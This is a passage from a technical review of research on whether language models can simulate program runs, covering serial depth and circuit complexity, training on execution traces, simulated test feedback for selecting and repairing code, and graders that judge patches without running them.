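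A long trace therefore doesn't mean that a problem is deep. Running `f` with a 300-digit modulus on a list of 1,002 numbers takes the same number of iterations, but nobody knows a shortcut for that computation.

### Trace length and errors

Chen and colleagues also checked which properties of a program go with wrong answers. They used 8,721 predictions on 313 Python programs, leaving out the C++ programs and the NetworkX routine. They measured trace length, peak state size (the most data a program holds at any step) and cumulative state load (the sum of the state sizes over all steps). Their statistical model estimated how the odds of an error change when a measure doubles, allowing for differences between tasks, model settings and sources of programs.

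| Measures included | Trace length | Peak state size | Cumulative state load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.05 (0.99–1.11) | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) | not included |
| All three | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.18 (1.01–1.39) | 0.86 (0.73–1.01) |

These are odds ratios with 95% intervals, so a value of 1 means no association. With two measures included, neither shows a clear association with errors. With all three included, longer traces and larger peaks are associated with more errors, while greater cumulative load seems to be associated with fewer. The three-measure estimates are hard to interpret because cumulative load is strongly correlated with the other two measures (0.92 and 0.93).

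Length could still affect the error rate, despite the lack of a clear association. A run about 1,000 times longer is ten doublings longer, so an odds ratio of 1.05 per doubling multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.6, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.9. A model that was wrong on half of the shorter runs could therefore be wrong on 47% to 74% of the longer ones.

The result is evidence against the idea that models follow every program step by step, with the same independent chance of a mistake at each step. If they did, a model that completed 90% of runs of some length correctly would complete 81% of runs twice as long, and its odds of an error would rise by a factor of 2.1. Under this assumption, doubling the length always at least doubles the odds of an error, but the measured factor was 1.05. Models may be using shortcuts, or a step may be much harder in some programs than in others.

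The analysis mainly compares different programs within the same task, so it removes the average difference between the short and long runs of the same program. That difference was about 23 points on the Python programs in the four high-reasoning settings.

Cyclomatic complexity, the count of independent paths through a program, didn't predict errors consistently either. Chen and colleagues tested it separately for each combination of model setting, program source and task. Of the 94 combinations with both right and wrong answers, 12 showed significantly more errors on more complex programs, while chance alone would produce about five. None of the 29 combinations that involved predicting final outputs on long runs showed this pattern.

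None of these measures is dependency depth. The trace of abc310_e is far longer for a 1,002-character input than for a five-character one, but the problem doesn't need more layers. An analysis of trace length could therefore miss a strong effect of depth. Chen and colleagues also added the adjusted analysis after peer review and call it exploratory.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many important machine learning tasks need more sequential steps and that adding parallel computation is not enough. They call this the serial scaling hypothesis. They define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and they believe this is true of predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

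Liu and colleagues begin their argument about mathematics with grade-school word problems, in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. Calculating such a network of quantities is a P-complete version of CVP, with arithmetic in place of logic gates. However, that result covers networks of any size, and a grade-school problem takes only a few steps. They also cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, in which longer chains of reasoning did better than a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. This is better evidence that serial steps help in practice. But longer reasoning also lets a model check its work or try another method, so the experiment doesn't show that the problems lack a shallow solution.

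The paper's rule of thumb is that a problem is probably inherently serial if its obvious solution is a long chain of quick steps that each depend on earlier ones. The loop in abc310_e fits this description, but the problem it solves is in TC0. An appendix to the paper makes an exception for computations whose state changes linearly and predictably, because they can skip steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly expect language models to need written reasoning for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation. Their example is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Low-depth circuits for this planning problem are widely believed not to exist.

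The opposing view is that ordinary code is either shallow enough or familiar enough for models to predict. The three CRUXEval functions and abc310_e support the claim that it is shallow. Familiarity is a plausible explanation for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, since most of its programs solve published contest problems. A model that succeeds because programs are shallow should also do well on unfamiliar ones of similar depth, while a model that relies on familiarity should do worse on them.

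High scores with written reasoning don't settle the disagreement, because the reasoning itself provides serial steps. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the worst case. They call for more experiments on how serial real tasks are, and want benchmarks to list inherently serial problems as a separate category.

### Typical circuits can be easy

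A typical random circuit can be much easier to evaluate than the worst case. Suppose we build a circuit by adding gates one at a time, each with two inputs chosen at random from the circuit's inputs and earlier gates. In *On the Depth of Randomly Generated Circuits* (1997), Tsukiji and Xhafa proved that the depth of such a circuit with n gates approaches 2e ln n, or about 5.4 ln n. For a million gates, that is about 75 layers. Evaluating random monotone circuits built this way therefore takes logarithmic depth on average, even though the general problem is P-complete.

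A benchmark designer can force a circuit to be deep by stacking layers of equal width, with each gate taking its inputs at random from the layer before, but the circuit may still be easy to predict. *Parallel Complexity of Random Boolean Circuits* (Machta, DeDeo and colleagues, 2011) shows that the values often settle quickly. With layers of 1,000 two-input gates, 40% of them OR and the rest AND, nearly every circuit reaches a layer of all 0s after about 31 layers, and every later layer is then all 0s too. Circuits made only of NOR gates (OR followed by NOT) soon alternate between layers of all 0s and all 1s, even though NOR gates alone can build any circuit.

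With three-input gates, the values don't settle if between a third and two thirds of the gates are OR. Machta and colleagues conclude that these circuits have to be evaluated one level at a time, but most of them have a shortcut. In a circuit with equal numbers of AND and OR gates, and half the values in each layer equal to 1, changing one input of a gate changes its output only a quarter of the time, because the other two inputs must both be 1 for an AND gate or both be 0 for an OR gate. Each gate feeds three others on average, so one change alters an average of 0.75 gates in the next layer, 0.56 in the layer after that, and soon none.

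Because the circuit is monotone, large differences also disappear. At a width of 1,000, almost any two starting points with equal numbers of 0s and 1s become identical after about 40 layers. A predictor can start from random bits 40 layers before the end and usually get the right output.

A deep benchmark needs gates that let small changes persist from layer to layer. Machta and colleagues found five-input gates that do this, including one that outputs 1 only when all its inputs are equal. A simpler option is a mixture of two-input gates: half XOR, a quarter AND and a quarter OR. One change then alters 1.5 gates in the next layer on average, and the AND and OR gates rule out the shortcut for circuits made only of XORs. Nobody has proved that typical circuits of this kind are hard, but they avoid the shortcuts above.

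### A test of depth at equal length

To test whether depth causes errors, a benchmark has to vary depth while keeping program length, total work and the form of the answer the same. For example, 2,048 gates can be arranged as 64 layers of 32 or 8 layers of 256. The question should be about the parity of the whole last layer. If it were about a single gate in that layer, most of the eight-layer circuit wouldn't affect the answer, because the gate depends on at most 254 others.

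In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) use generated circuits to study models that repeat a block of layers. They set each circuit's exact depth and width independently, make half the answers true and half false, and verify every instance with separate code. They also distinguish wrong answers from answers that are neither true nor false, which matters because a model can score below the guessing rate by answering in the wrong form.

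A test of depth needs models that do well on the shallow version, since otherwise accuracy has little room to fall. Viakhirev and colleagues therefore decided in advance to exclude any model whose best accuracy on a task was below 30% or no more than 5 points above guessing. One of their models scored at most 64% on circuits, where guessing gives 50%.

Circuits aren't the only option, but each task has its own complication:

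| Deep version | Shallow control | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers of 32 gates | 8 layers of 256 gates | Values may settle or lose their dependence on early layers |
| A chain of 64 pointers | 64 separate pointers | Squaring the pointer table takes only 6 rounds |
| A hash function applied 64 times in a row | 64 separate hashes | Even one hash may be too much work |

In a pointer chain, each table entry gives the position of the next entry to read. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that changing the number of hops adjusts the difficulty. Because this task is in NC, it can test whether a model handles a longer chain but not whether it can solve P-complete problems.

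*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one transformer layer needs more written steps as the table grows, if the chain is long enough. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound on the number of steps is √(n/(Hdp)), where n is the number of table entries, H the number of attention heads, d the numbers per token and p the bits per number. With 64 heads, 8,192 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, Hdp is about 8.4 million, so the bound is below one step for tables with fewer entries than that, which includes most that would fit in a prompt.

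Hash functions have no known shortcut when a program applies them repeatedly, but a model may fail at the arithmetic inside a single hash. Rule 110 has much simpler steps, because each cell's update is a lookup on three bits. A row of 200 cells still has far too many possible states for a table. Rule 90 is a good control because it needs about as much code and memory but has the XOR shortcut described earlier.

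Each version should run both with and without written reasoning. With written reasoning, a model that records every gate's value writes 2,048 values for either circuit, so its accuracy should be similar on both. Without it, the model might be able to evaluate the eight-layer circuit in one forward pass but not the 64-layer circuit. If depth limits the model, accuracy should be much lower on the deeper circuit only when the model can't write out its reasoning. With 400 circuits of each kind, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 2.5 points, so a large effect would be easy to see.

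This would show whether depth causes errors, but not how deep ordinary programs are. To measure that, researchers could calculate the dependency depth of real runs, look for shortcuts, and compare the errors on those runs with errors on artificial programs of the same depth.

Changing a real program slightly without changing its depth could test for familiarity. In abc310_e, replacing `zeros + 1` with `zeros + 2` keeps every update linear, but the program no longer solves the contest problem. On the long input it prints 377,253, while a model that relies on recognizing the problem would still answer 251,502.

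## Can a model's simulated run replace a real one?

A model that reliably predicted what a program prints could test code without installing or running it. It would simulate the program on each test input and compare the predicted output with the expected one. Since 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere have trained models to do this. On short tests of single-file contest programs, the simulated runs have come close to real ones. The evidence doesn't yet extend to longer runs or whole software projects.

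### Training on recorded runs

Language models mostly learn about code from its text. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team describes another approach in *CWM* (2025). The team trained Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, partly on records of what Python programs did when they ran. Each step of a record gives the values of the local variables, followed by the line that runs next. A simplified record of `f([3, 5, 2], 11)` begins like this, with dots for unchanged values:

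```
{xs: [3, 5, 2], m: 11}          s = 1
{xs: .., m: .., s: 1}           for x in xs:
{xs: .., m: .., s: .., x: 3}    s = (s * s + x) % m
{xs: .., m: .., s: 4, x: ..}    for x in xs:
```

The records cover 120 million functions, solutions to contest problems, and the tests of more than 21,000 runnable copies of software repositories. They leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

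For the contest solutions, the team discarded traces with more than 10,000 events or more than a megabyte of data. Only 33,000 of 262,000 solutions remained. The earlier function `count`, which loops over a text of 0s and 1s, runs four lines per character, so a text of about 2,500 characters would reach the 10,000-event limit.

To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained several smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. It tested them on CRUXEval's output task and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software repositories for a model to fix.

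| Extra training data | CRUXEval outputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and recorded agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but left the repair score at about 18.5%. Only the agent sessions, in which a model edits files and runs commands, raised the repair score further. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason to measure output prediction separately from the ability to complete software tasks.

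The full-size model could either write a whole trace in the recorded format or give the return value directly. On CRUXEval, it got 87.7% of outputs right with the whole trace and 58.1% without it, as one would expect if written steps supply serial computation. Free-form reasoning got 94.3% right but used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace.

In a separate test on CRUXEval, the model got 88.0% of outputs right, and the variable values in its traces were exactly right at 96.9% of steps on average. A trace of 497 tokens has roughly 20 steps. If errors were independent, only about half of traces that long would have none, so the errors probably cluster in a few programs or often don't affect the output.

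### Traces in plain language

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on traces rewritten as ordinary explanations. They recorded runs in much the same way, with the same limits on length and size, then had another language model, Qwen3-32B, describe each run step by step. They discarded descriptions that ended with the wrong output, which left about 80 million descriptions of runs of ordinary functions and 115,000 of contest programs.

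Plain language is closer to the reasoning that models already write. It can also explain the purpose of a step and summarize a repetitive loop. But a summary omits steps, and the filter tests only the final output. In one published example, a function finds the largest sum of neighbouring items in [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The description covers two iterations, then summarizes the rest as a repeating process in which a stored value grows by 1 each time. The value actually stays at 1, but the final answer is correct, so the filter does not catch the error.

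Training on the descriptions still raised the CRUXEval score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 48.5% to 75.5%, and that of the 3-billion-parameter version from 37.5% to 68.0%.

Maimon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model received a contest program and an input, reasoned about the run, and predicted what the program would print. It got a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, whether or not its reasoning was accurate. On two sets of contest programs, this stage raised the accuracy of a model built on Code World Model from 30% and 38% to about 89% on both.

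A model that tests its own code has to be good at both writing programs and simulating them. Maimon and colleagues trained one version of the 32-billion-parameter model on both tasks and had it predict the outputs of its own solutions. It was right 80.2% of the time on problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 86.5% on problems from LiveCodeBench. The original Code World Model scored 57.7% and 68.6% on its own solutions. A version trained only to predict outputs scored 85.0% and 88.6%, so training on both tasks lowered accuracy somewhat. The drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model on CodeContests, from 74.6% with prediction alone to 68.4% with both tasks.

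### Choosing among candidate programs

A contest problem usually comes with one to four public tests, which are example inputs with their correct outputs. A larger set of private tests determines whether a program counts as a solution. Maimon and colleagues had the model write several candidate programs, simulate each on the public tests, and submit the one it predicted would pass the most. It broke ties at random.

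This kind of selection can tolerate many wrong predictions. Suppose two of four candidates are correct, and the model mispredicts one output of the first. That candidate now appears to fail a test, but the second correct one still ranks first. A faulty program gains from an error only if the model predicts exactly the output the test expects, which is unlikely for a long answer but easy when the answer is only yes or no. The model also simulates without access to the problem or the expected output, which makes it harder to report what the program should have printed rather than what it does print.

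Simulated selection raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points over submitting a single attempt, according to the paper's results section, although its introduction puts the gain at up to 5.5 points. The models had seen the public tests when they wrote their programs, but the programs often failed those tests. On CodeContests, a single attempt by Qwen3-32B passed the public tests 56.3% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts passed them on 79.0% of problems.

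Actually running the same tests gave slightly better selections than simulating them. The gap was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 32-billion one, and it shrank when a separate copy of the smaller model was used only to predict outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only for prediction correctly predicted 86.1% of the outputs of programs written by another model, Qwen3-32B, and its selections were almost as good as those from real tests.

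### Repairing code from simulated feedback

The model can also use a simulated failure to fix its program. One problem asks whether typing a string s can produce a string t if the typist may press Backspace instead of any character. The model's first program kept track of every text that could be on the screen, but it didn't allow Backspace on an empty screen. The expected answers for the public test are YES, NO, NO and YES, and the model correctly predicted that its program would print NO four times. By comparing the two, it found the missing case and fixed the program. It then simulated the new version, got the expected answers and submitted that version.

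Maimon and colleagues allowed up to ten versions of each program, and the model used 3.3 on average. They compared simulated feedback with real feedback for the same model, and with a model trained only to solve problems, which got no feedback:

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solving without feedback | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Repair with simulated feedback | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Repair with real feedback | 65.3% | 63.8% |

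Simulated feedback came within about two points of real feedback. But real feedback added only 4.5 and 2.8 points on the two problem sets, compared with no feedback, so simulation gave about half of that gain. Each set has fewer than 300 problems, so differences of one or two points are uncertain.

On CodeContests, the model's first programs solved 57.8% of the problems, fewer than the model trained only to solve them did. Its later changes fixed a failing program in 10.4% of cases and broke a working one in 5.0%, for a net gain of 5.4 points.

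Without the extra training, the same procedure lowered the share of problems that models solved with a single submission. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell by 10.6 percentage points on CodeContests and 20.1 on LiveCodeBench. For the original Code World Model, it fell by 4.8 and 7.4. Maimon and colleagues examined attempts by hand and found that the models predicted the outputs poorly and didn't use the feedback. The researchers didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which predict short runs much better and might not need special training.

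### When the real run uses the wrong program

Running code gives its exact output, but the code may be wrong. This is a risk in LiveCodeBench's test-output task, where a model has to write a program before it can run one. The DUET system of Han and colleagues therefore combines real runs of generated programs with simulated runs of pseudocode.

With ten predictions per question and a majority vote, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75.5% by running its programs and 74.1% by simulating pseudocode. Simulating actual code instead of pseudocode scored 72.2%, perhaps because pseudocode has fewer details to follow. Combining program runs with simulated pseudocode scored 81.1%, but it used twice as many predictions as either method alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra votes.

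The two methods make different mistakes. In one case, the pseudocode for arranging numbers in a list was correct, but the program left out a sorting step, so running it gave the wrong answer. In another, the model had to find the fewest digits to delete from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. Its pseudocode was correct, but while simulating it, the model counted two zeros instead of one and answered that no deletions were necessary. The correct answer is two, since deleting the final 4 and 7 leaves 22450.

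When the generated program had failed at least one test, simulated pseudocode was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for running the program. Simulation often did better on runs of up to about 100 executed lines, but running the code was more reliable on longer ones.

Han and colleagues also used the predicted outputs as tests to choose among programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the chosen program was correct 55.9% of the time when the tests came from simulated pseudocode, 48.6% when they came from running generated code, and 57.4% when both were used. They suggest that running code did poorly because tests made from a model's faulty programs can't reliably expose the same faults in its other programs.

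These results support using simulation as a second opinion on the correct answer, but not to find out what a given program prints.

### Replacing imagined runs with real ones

Lee and Huang (2026) made the opposite change in *SolidCoder*. They started from CodeSIM, a system in which a model writes a plan and a program and checks both partly by simulating how they would run. In one example, the task is to move the items of a list one place to the right. The model traces a faulty program, concludes that the output is correct and accepts the program, but actually running it produces a different list.

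SolidCoder runs the program in an isolated environment for up to five seconds. New test inputs come without correct outputs, so the model writes checks on properties of the result. For a sorting program, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. SolidCoder also prompts the model for difficult inputs before the model plans the program, and reruns every failed test after each repair.

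On 165 CodeContests problems, GPT-4o solved 77.0% with SolidCoder and 72.7% with CodeSIM, a difference of seven problems. Two newer models scored 4.2 and 3.0 percentage points higher with SolidCoder than with CodeSIM. GPT-4o used about 50% more tokens with SolidCoder.

SolidCoder differs from CodeSIM in several ways, so Lee and Huang also removed its parts one at a time, using GPT-4o on the same problems. Replacing real runs with simulated ones lowered the score by 7.9 points. Removing the early search for difficult inputs lowered it more, by 23.7 points.

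SolidCoder also keeps one imagined run as a first check before the real ones, and removing it lowered the score by 13.0 points. This suggests that an imagined run can help find errors even when it is too unreliable to serve as the final check. The ranking of SolidCoder's parts is less certain because it comes from one model and one set of problems.

### Programs that are expensive to run

Simulation has worked best on programs that are already easy to run. A contest solution is usually a single file that reads and prints text, so real tests need little setup. Simulation would save much more effort on software with many dependencies or very long runs. Maimon and colleagues mention a machine-learning benchmark on which a run can take nine hours, but they tested only single-file contest programs and leave whole repositories to future work.

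Longer runs are also harder to simulate. The training traces stop at 10,000 events, and even the best model that Chen and colleagues tested was less accurate on longer inputs. Maimon and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms. A run of `f` with a 300-digit modulus is almost entirely such arithmetic.

The comparison with real tests also uses the same short inputs for simulated and real runs, although a grader that runs code can easily try longer ones. The repaired Backspace program stores every text that could be on the screen. If s is "abc" repeated 20 times, there are billions of these texts, so the program would run out of time or memory. A real run on that input would reveal the problem. A model couldn't simulate the run step by step, so it would have to infer the growth from the code.

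Training a simulator also requires real runs, which supply the recorded traces and the correct outputs for the rewards. Maimon and colleagues used real feedback when they trained their model to repair code. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of runs after training, but the developer must still build environments first.

Meta's team also relied on real tests when it used Code World Model on software repositories. The model wrote 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified problem, along with new tests, and the team ran the tests to choose a patch. This method solved 65.8% of the problems, compared with 53.9% for a single attempt and 58.4% for choosing the most common patch without running anything.

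A model can sometimes answer a question that running the program can't settle, such as whether it will ever stop. The Meta team tested this on 230 small Python programs, half of which run forever on some input. With written reasoning, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both scored 94%, so this ability doesn't seem to depend on Code World Model's training on traces. The team warns that success on small programs may not carry over to real software, where infinite loops are rare and hard to find.

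## How accurate are graders that read a patch without running it?

Outside programming contests, coding models mostly produce patches to large repositories. Two groups of tests usually determine whether a patch counts as correct. Fail-to-pass tests, which come with the bug fix, fail on the old code and should pass on the patched code. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must keep passing. An execution-free grader reads the patch and the repository, often with the tests, and predicts whether every test in both groups would pass.

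Grading a patch without running it requires less than predicting its output. The answer is only yes or no, so guessing is right half the time if half the patches are correct. The grader also doesn't need to work out every value. If a test checks only that a list isn't empty, the contents of the list don't matter, and if a patch crashes on its first line, nothing after that line matters. Many graders also see a reference patch, a known correct solution, so they can focus on where the two patches differ and judge whether both would get the same test results.

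In the worst case, judging a patch without running it is no easier than evaluating a large circuit, because a test can assert that the circuit outputs 1. But a real patch can be hard to judge even when the run it affects is very short.

### A function that hides Python's own

Ugare and Chandra give an example from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django printed two-digit years wrongly for years before 1000, and two patches tried to fix this:

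```python
# Patch 1
def y(self):
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
def y(self):
    return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100 and returns "76". Patch 1 seems to return "76" too, because Python's built-in `format` would turn 476 into "0476", which ends in "76". A grader that reasoned freely concluded that the patches were equivalent.

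However, the file being patched defines its own function called `format`, and Python checks the current file for a name before checking the built-in functions. Patch 1 therefore calls Django's `format`, which takes a date and reads the "d" in "04d" as a request for the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so Python raises an error. The test for early years fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2.

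The grader went wrong because it didn't look up which function the name referred to. The run takes only a few steps, so the amount of serial computation didn't cause the mistake.

### A template for the grader's reasoning

Ugare and Chandra's graders, which couldn't run the repository's code, had up to 100 steps to explore it and could run small separate scripts to find out how Python behaves. In the standard version, the model reasoned however it liked. In the other version, the prompt included a template with these parts to fill in:

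1. what each patch changes and what the tests check
2. whether each test passes under each patch, with a trace of the code that leads to that result
3. a test on which the patches get different results, or an argument that no such test exists
4. a conclusion that follows from these entries

In the Django case, filling in the trace led the grader to look up `format` and find the error.

The first experiment used 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Ugare and Chandra chose difficult pairs, including patches that looked alike but got different test results. The grader was Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

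| | Standard reasoning | With template |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

The template nearly halved the errors but took 2.8 times as many steps. The percentages are consistent with a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If that was the set, errors fell from 22 to 7 on equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on non-equivalent ones. The template therefore did less to prevent a faulty patch from being judged equivalent to a correct one, which is the error that lets bad code through.

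The second experiment was closer to how a developer would use such a grader. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches from one coding agent, half of them correct, and had the grader compare each with the reference patch. The grader could also read the new tests.

| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, without the repository | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
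| Exploring the repository, standard reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the repository, with template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A program that measured only how similar the text of the two patches was scored 73%, using the cut-off that worked best on these same patches. Exploring the repository didn't help Opus 4.5 until the template was added. With 200 patches, a score of 93% has a margin of error of about four points.

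The grader's remaining errors were of three kinds. Sometimes it assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, even though the template required this. Sometimes it guessed what an outside library did from its function names, because the source code wasn't available. And sometimes it found a real difference between two patches but wrongly concluded that no test would reveal it.

The template didn't help every model on every task. Ugare and Chandra also asked agents to find the faulty lines behind a failing test for each of 90 Java bugs. With the template, Opus 4.5 covered all the faulty regions in five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs, up from 43.3%, but Sonnet 4.5 fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how code behaves, the template raised Opus 4.5's score by almost nine points and Sonnet 4.5's by less than one.

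### A certificate that nothing checks

Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate and write that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own error analysis shows that graders did skip parts of the code. The agent is told to give evidence, but no program tests whether its entries are true.

A simple rule can check each step of a complete execution trace against the step before it. To check a template entry such as "this test passes because `format` pads the year to four digits", someone has to go back to the code and work out what `format` does, which is the task the grader was supposed to do. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that their certificates can't be checked automatically as formal proofs can, though they designed them to be easier for a person to review than a full record of the agent's actions. They scored only the final answers, and they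 accept that a grader may sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

A detailed certificate can also make a wrong answer look better supported. One of the 15 questions was whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a real case where the directory name could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had missed that another part of the program already handled that case.

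False claims about existing code also cause errors when agents write patches. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes an agent that claimed the code already handled every email field in a numbered series. The code handled only the first two, and the agent submitted an incorrect patch. An agent filling in a template can still write down a false claim like this one, because the template has no way to reject it.

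Software can check a formal proof mechanically. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides formal specifications, implementations and machine-checkable proofs for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Ugare and Chandra consider this approach impractical for arbitrary repositories, because someone would first have to define the exact meaning of every language and framework involved. A proof also shows only that the code meets the formal specification, which may not match the original request, so *SWE-Proof* also uses language models as auditors.

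### Fixed rules for reaching a verdict

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between an unchecked template and a formal proof. The model still chooses what to investigate, but an ordinary program, called the harness, records the evidence and determines when it allows a verdict.

The harness grades each entry as "filled" if it contains only the model's text, "cited" if it also points to a file and line that exist, and "witnessed" if the harness itself ran code and observed the result. When the grader isn't allowed to run code, "cited" is the highest grade an entry can get.

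To accept a patch, the model must confirm that each test in a sample exists and record a cited analysis and a predicted result for it. It must also make the best case for the opposite verdict, work out its least certain result again, and account for the tests it didn't trace. If any recorded result is a failure, the harness blocks the acceptance and shows the model the reason. The model can then continue, but it has only 60 turns, and ending without a permitted verdict counts as a wrong answer.

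These rules prevent a verdict from contradicting its evidence, and anyone can reapply them later without the model. They don't establish whether the evidence is true. In the Django example, an entry could cite the line that calls `format`, wrongly identify the function as Python's built-in, and still count as cited. He and colleagues state this limit.

They tested the system without a reference patch, on repositories newer than the models. One set had 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, half of them bad. Most came from problems on which some submitted patches had passed and others had failed, so the grader couldn't do well just by judging how hard the problem was. The published scores work out to roughly these counts:

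| Model and method | Bad patches rejected (of 64) | Good patches accepted (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, plain agent | 29 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8, Ugare and Chandra's template | 28 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8, Agentic Interpretation | 35 | 55 |
| GLM-5, plain agent | 10 | 60 |
| GLM-5, Ugare and Chandra's template | 11 | 57 |
| GLM-5, Agentic Interpretation | 28 | 52 |

Without the harness's rules, both models accepted nearly all the good patches but also most of the bad ones. Ugare and Chandra's template made almost no difference, and Opus 4.8's overall accuracy was about 69%, far below the 93% that the older Opus 4.5 had reached in their experiment. The experiments differ in several ways, including the missing reference patch, the newer repositories and the choice of patches, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But graders evidently shouldn't be expected to reach 93% when nobody has solved the problem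 yet.

The second set was harder. It paired a successful and a failed attempt by the same model on the same task, and the median solution was 844 lines long. Opus 4.8 was right on 65.5% of these patches as a plain agent, 69.0% with Ugare and Chandra's template and 71.0% with Agentic Interpretation. GLM-5 scored close to 50% with all three methods, which is no better than guessing.

He and colleagues ran their own system three times but each alternative only once, and they claim no effect for Opus 4.8. The improvement for GLM-5 on the first set is much larger. To find its source, they measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bad patches a grader rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. GLM-5 scored 0.27 with Ugare and Chandra's template and 0.30 when the harness also kept a lasting record of the entries. An early version of the new template and rules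 raised the score to 0.38. The full system, which adds the stricter requirements for accepting a patch and clears old search results from the model's context, reached 0.54. Requiring the model to justify an acceptance therefore seems to have mattered more than keeping a record of what it had found.

The "witnessed" grade is much stronger, though it requires running code. In a test by He and colleagues, GLM-5 was asked to trigger the fault in 142 faulty Java programs and in their corrected versions. The harness confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the corrected ones, although the model tried to trigger the fault in 138 of them.

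### Graders trained on test results

Ugare and Chandra, and He and colleagues, prompted general-purpose models. Other researchers train a model specifically to grade, using patches with known test results. These graders output a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often measure them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 50% for a grader that guesses.

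*SWE-RM* trained its grader on about 100,000 attempts by coding agents. The grader reads the patch and the full log of how the agent produced it, including every command and response. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the agent solved the problem. The grader doesn't run any code, but the log can contain output from code the agent ran, so the score may still depend on execution.

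The grader's AUC was 78.3% and 76.8% on attempts by two Qwen coding models. Picking the attempt it scored highest out of 32 for each SWE-bench Verified problem raised the share solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for the smaller model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a grader that uses evidence from the repository to score a patch. From the problem description and the reference patch, it writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect, which tests would confirm it and what else might break. A separate agent searches the repository for the answer to each question, using read-only commands. The grader then uses the answers to score the new patch. Zeng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on examples of this process written by GLM-5, keeping only those whose verdict matched the real test results.

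In one case, a patch to the plotting library matplotlib fixed a problem with the colour of axis text and passed the tests, but looked quite different from the reference patch. DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier trained grader, gave it 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless found that the fix covered both axes and kept the intended colour settings, and gave it 0.996.

On 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 81.0%, 14.3 points higher than DeepSWE Verifier, the best of the four trained open graders in the comparison. On 276 patches from a multilingual benchmark, its AUC was 72.1%, a lead of 9.2 points.

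The search for evidence explains only a small part of the 14.3-point difference. Dockerless scored 78.3% without asking any questions, so the questions added 2.7 points. Its training probably accounts for some of the rest, and the reference patch may too. *SWE-RM* says that DeepSWE Verifier reads the agent's log and the patch, and doesn't mention a reference. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 75.9% without any special training when it could see the reference but couldn't explore the repository. The comparison leaves out the *SWE-RM* grader, whose published scores come from a different set of attempts.

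### Rewards from reading and from real tests

Zeng and colleagues then used Dockerless as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter coding model with three different rewards and measured the share of problems it solved on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
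| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

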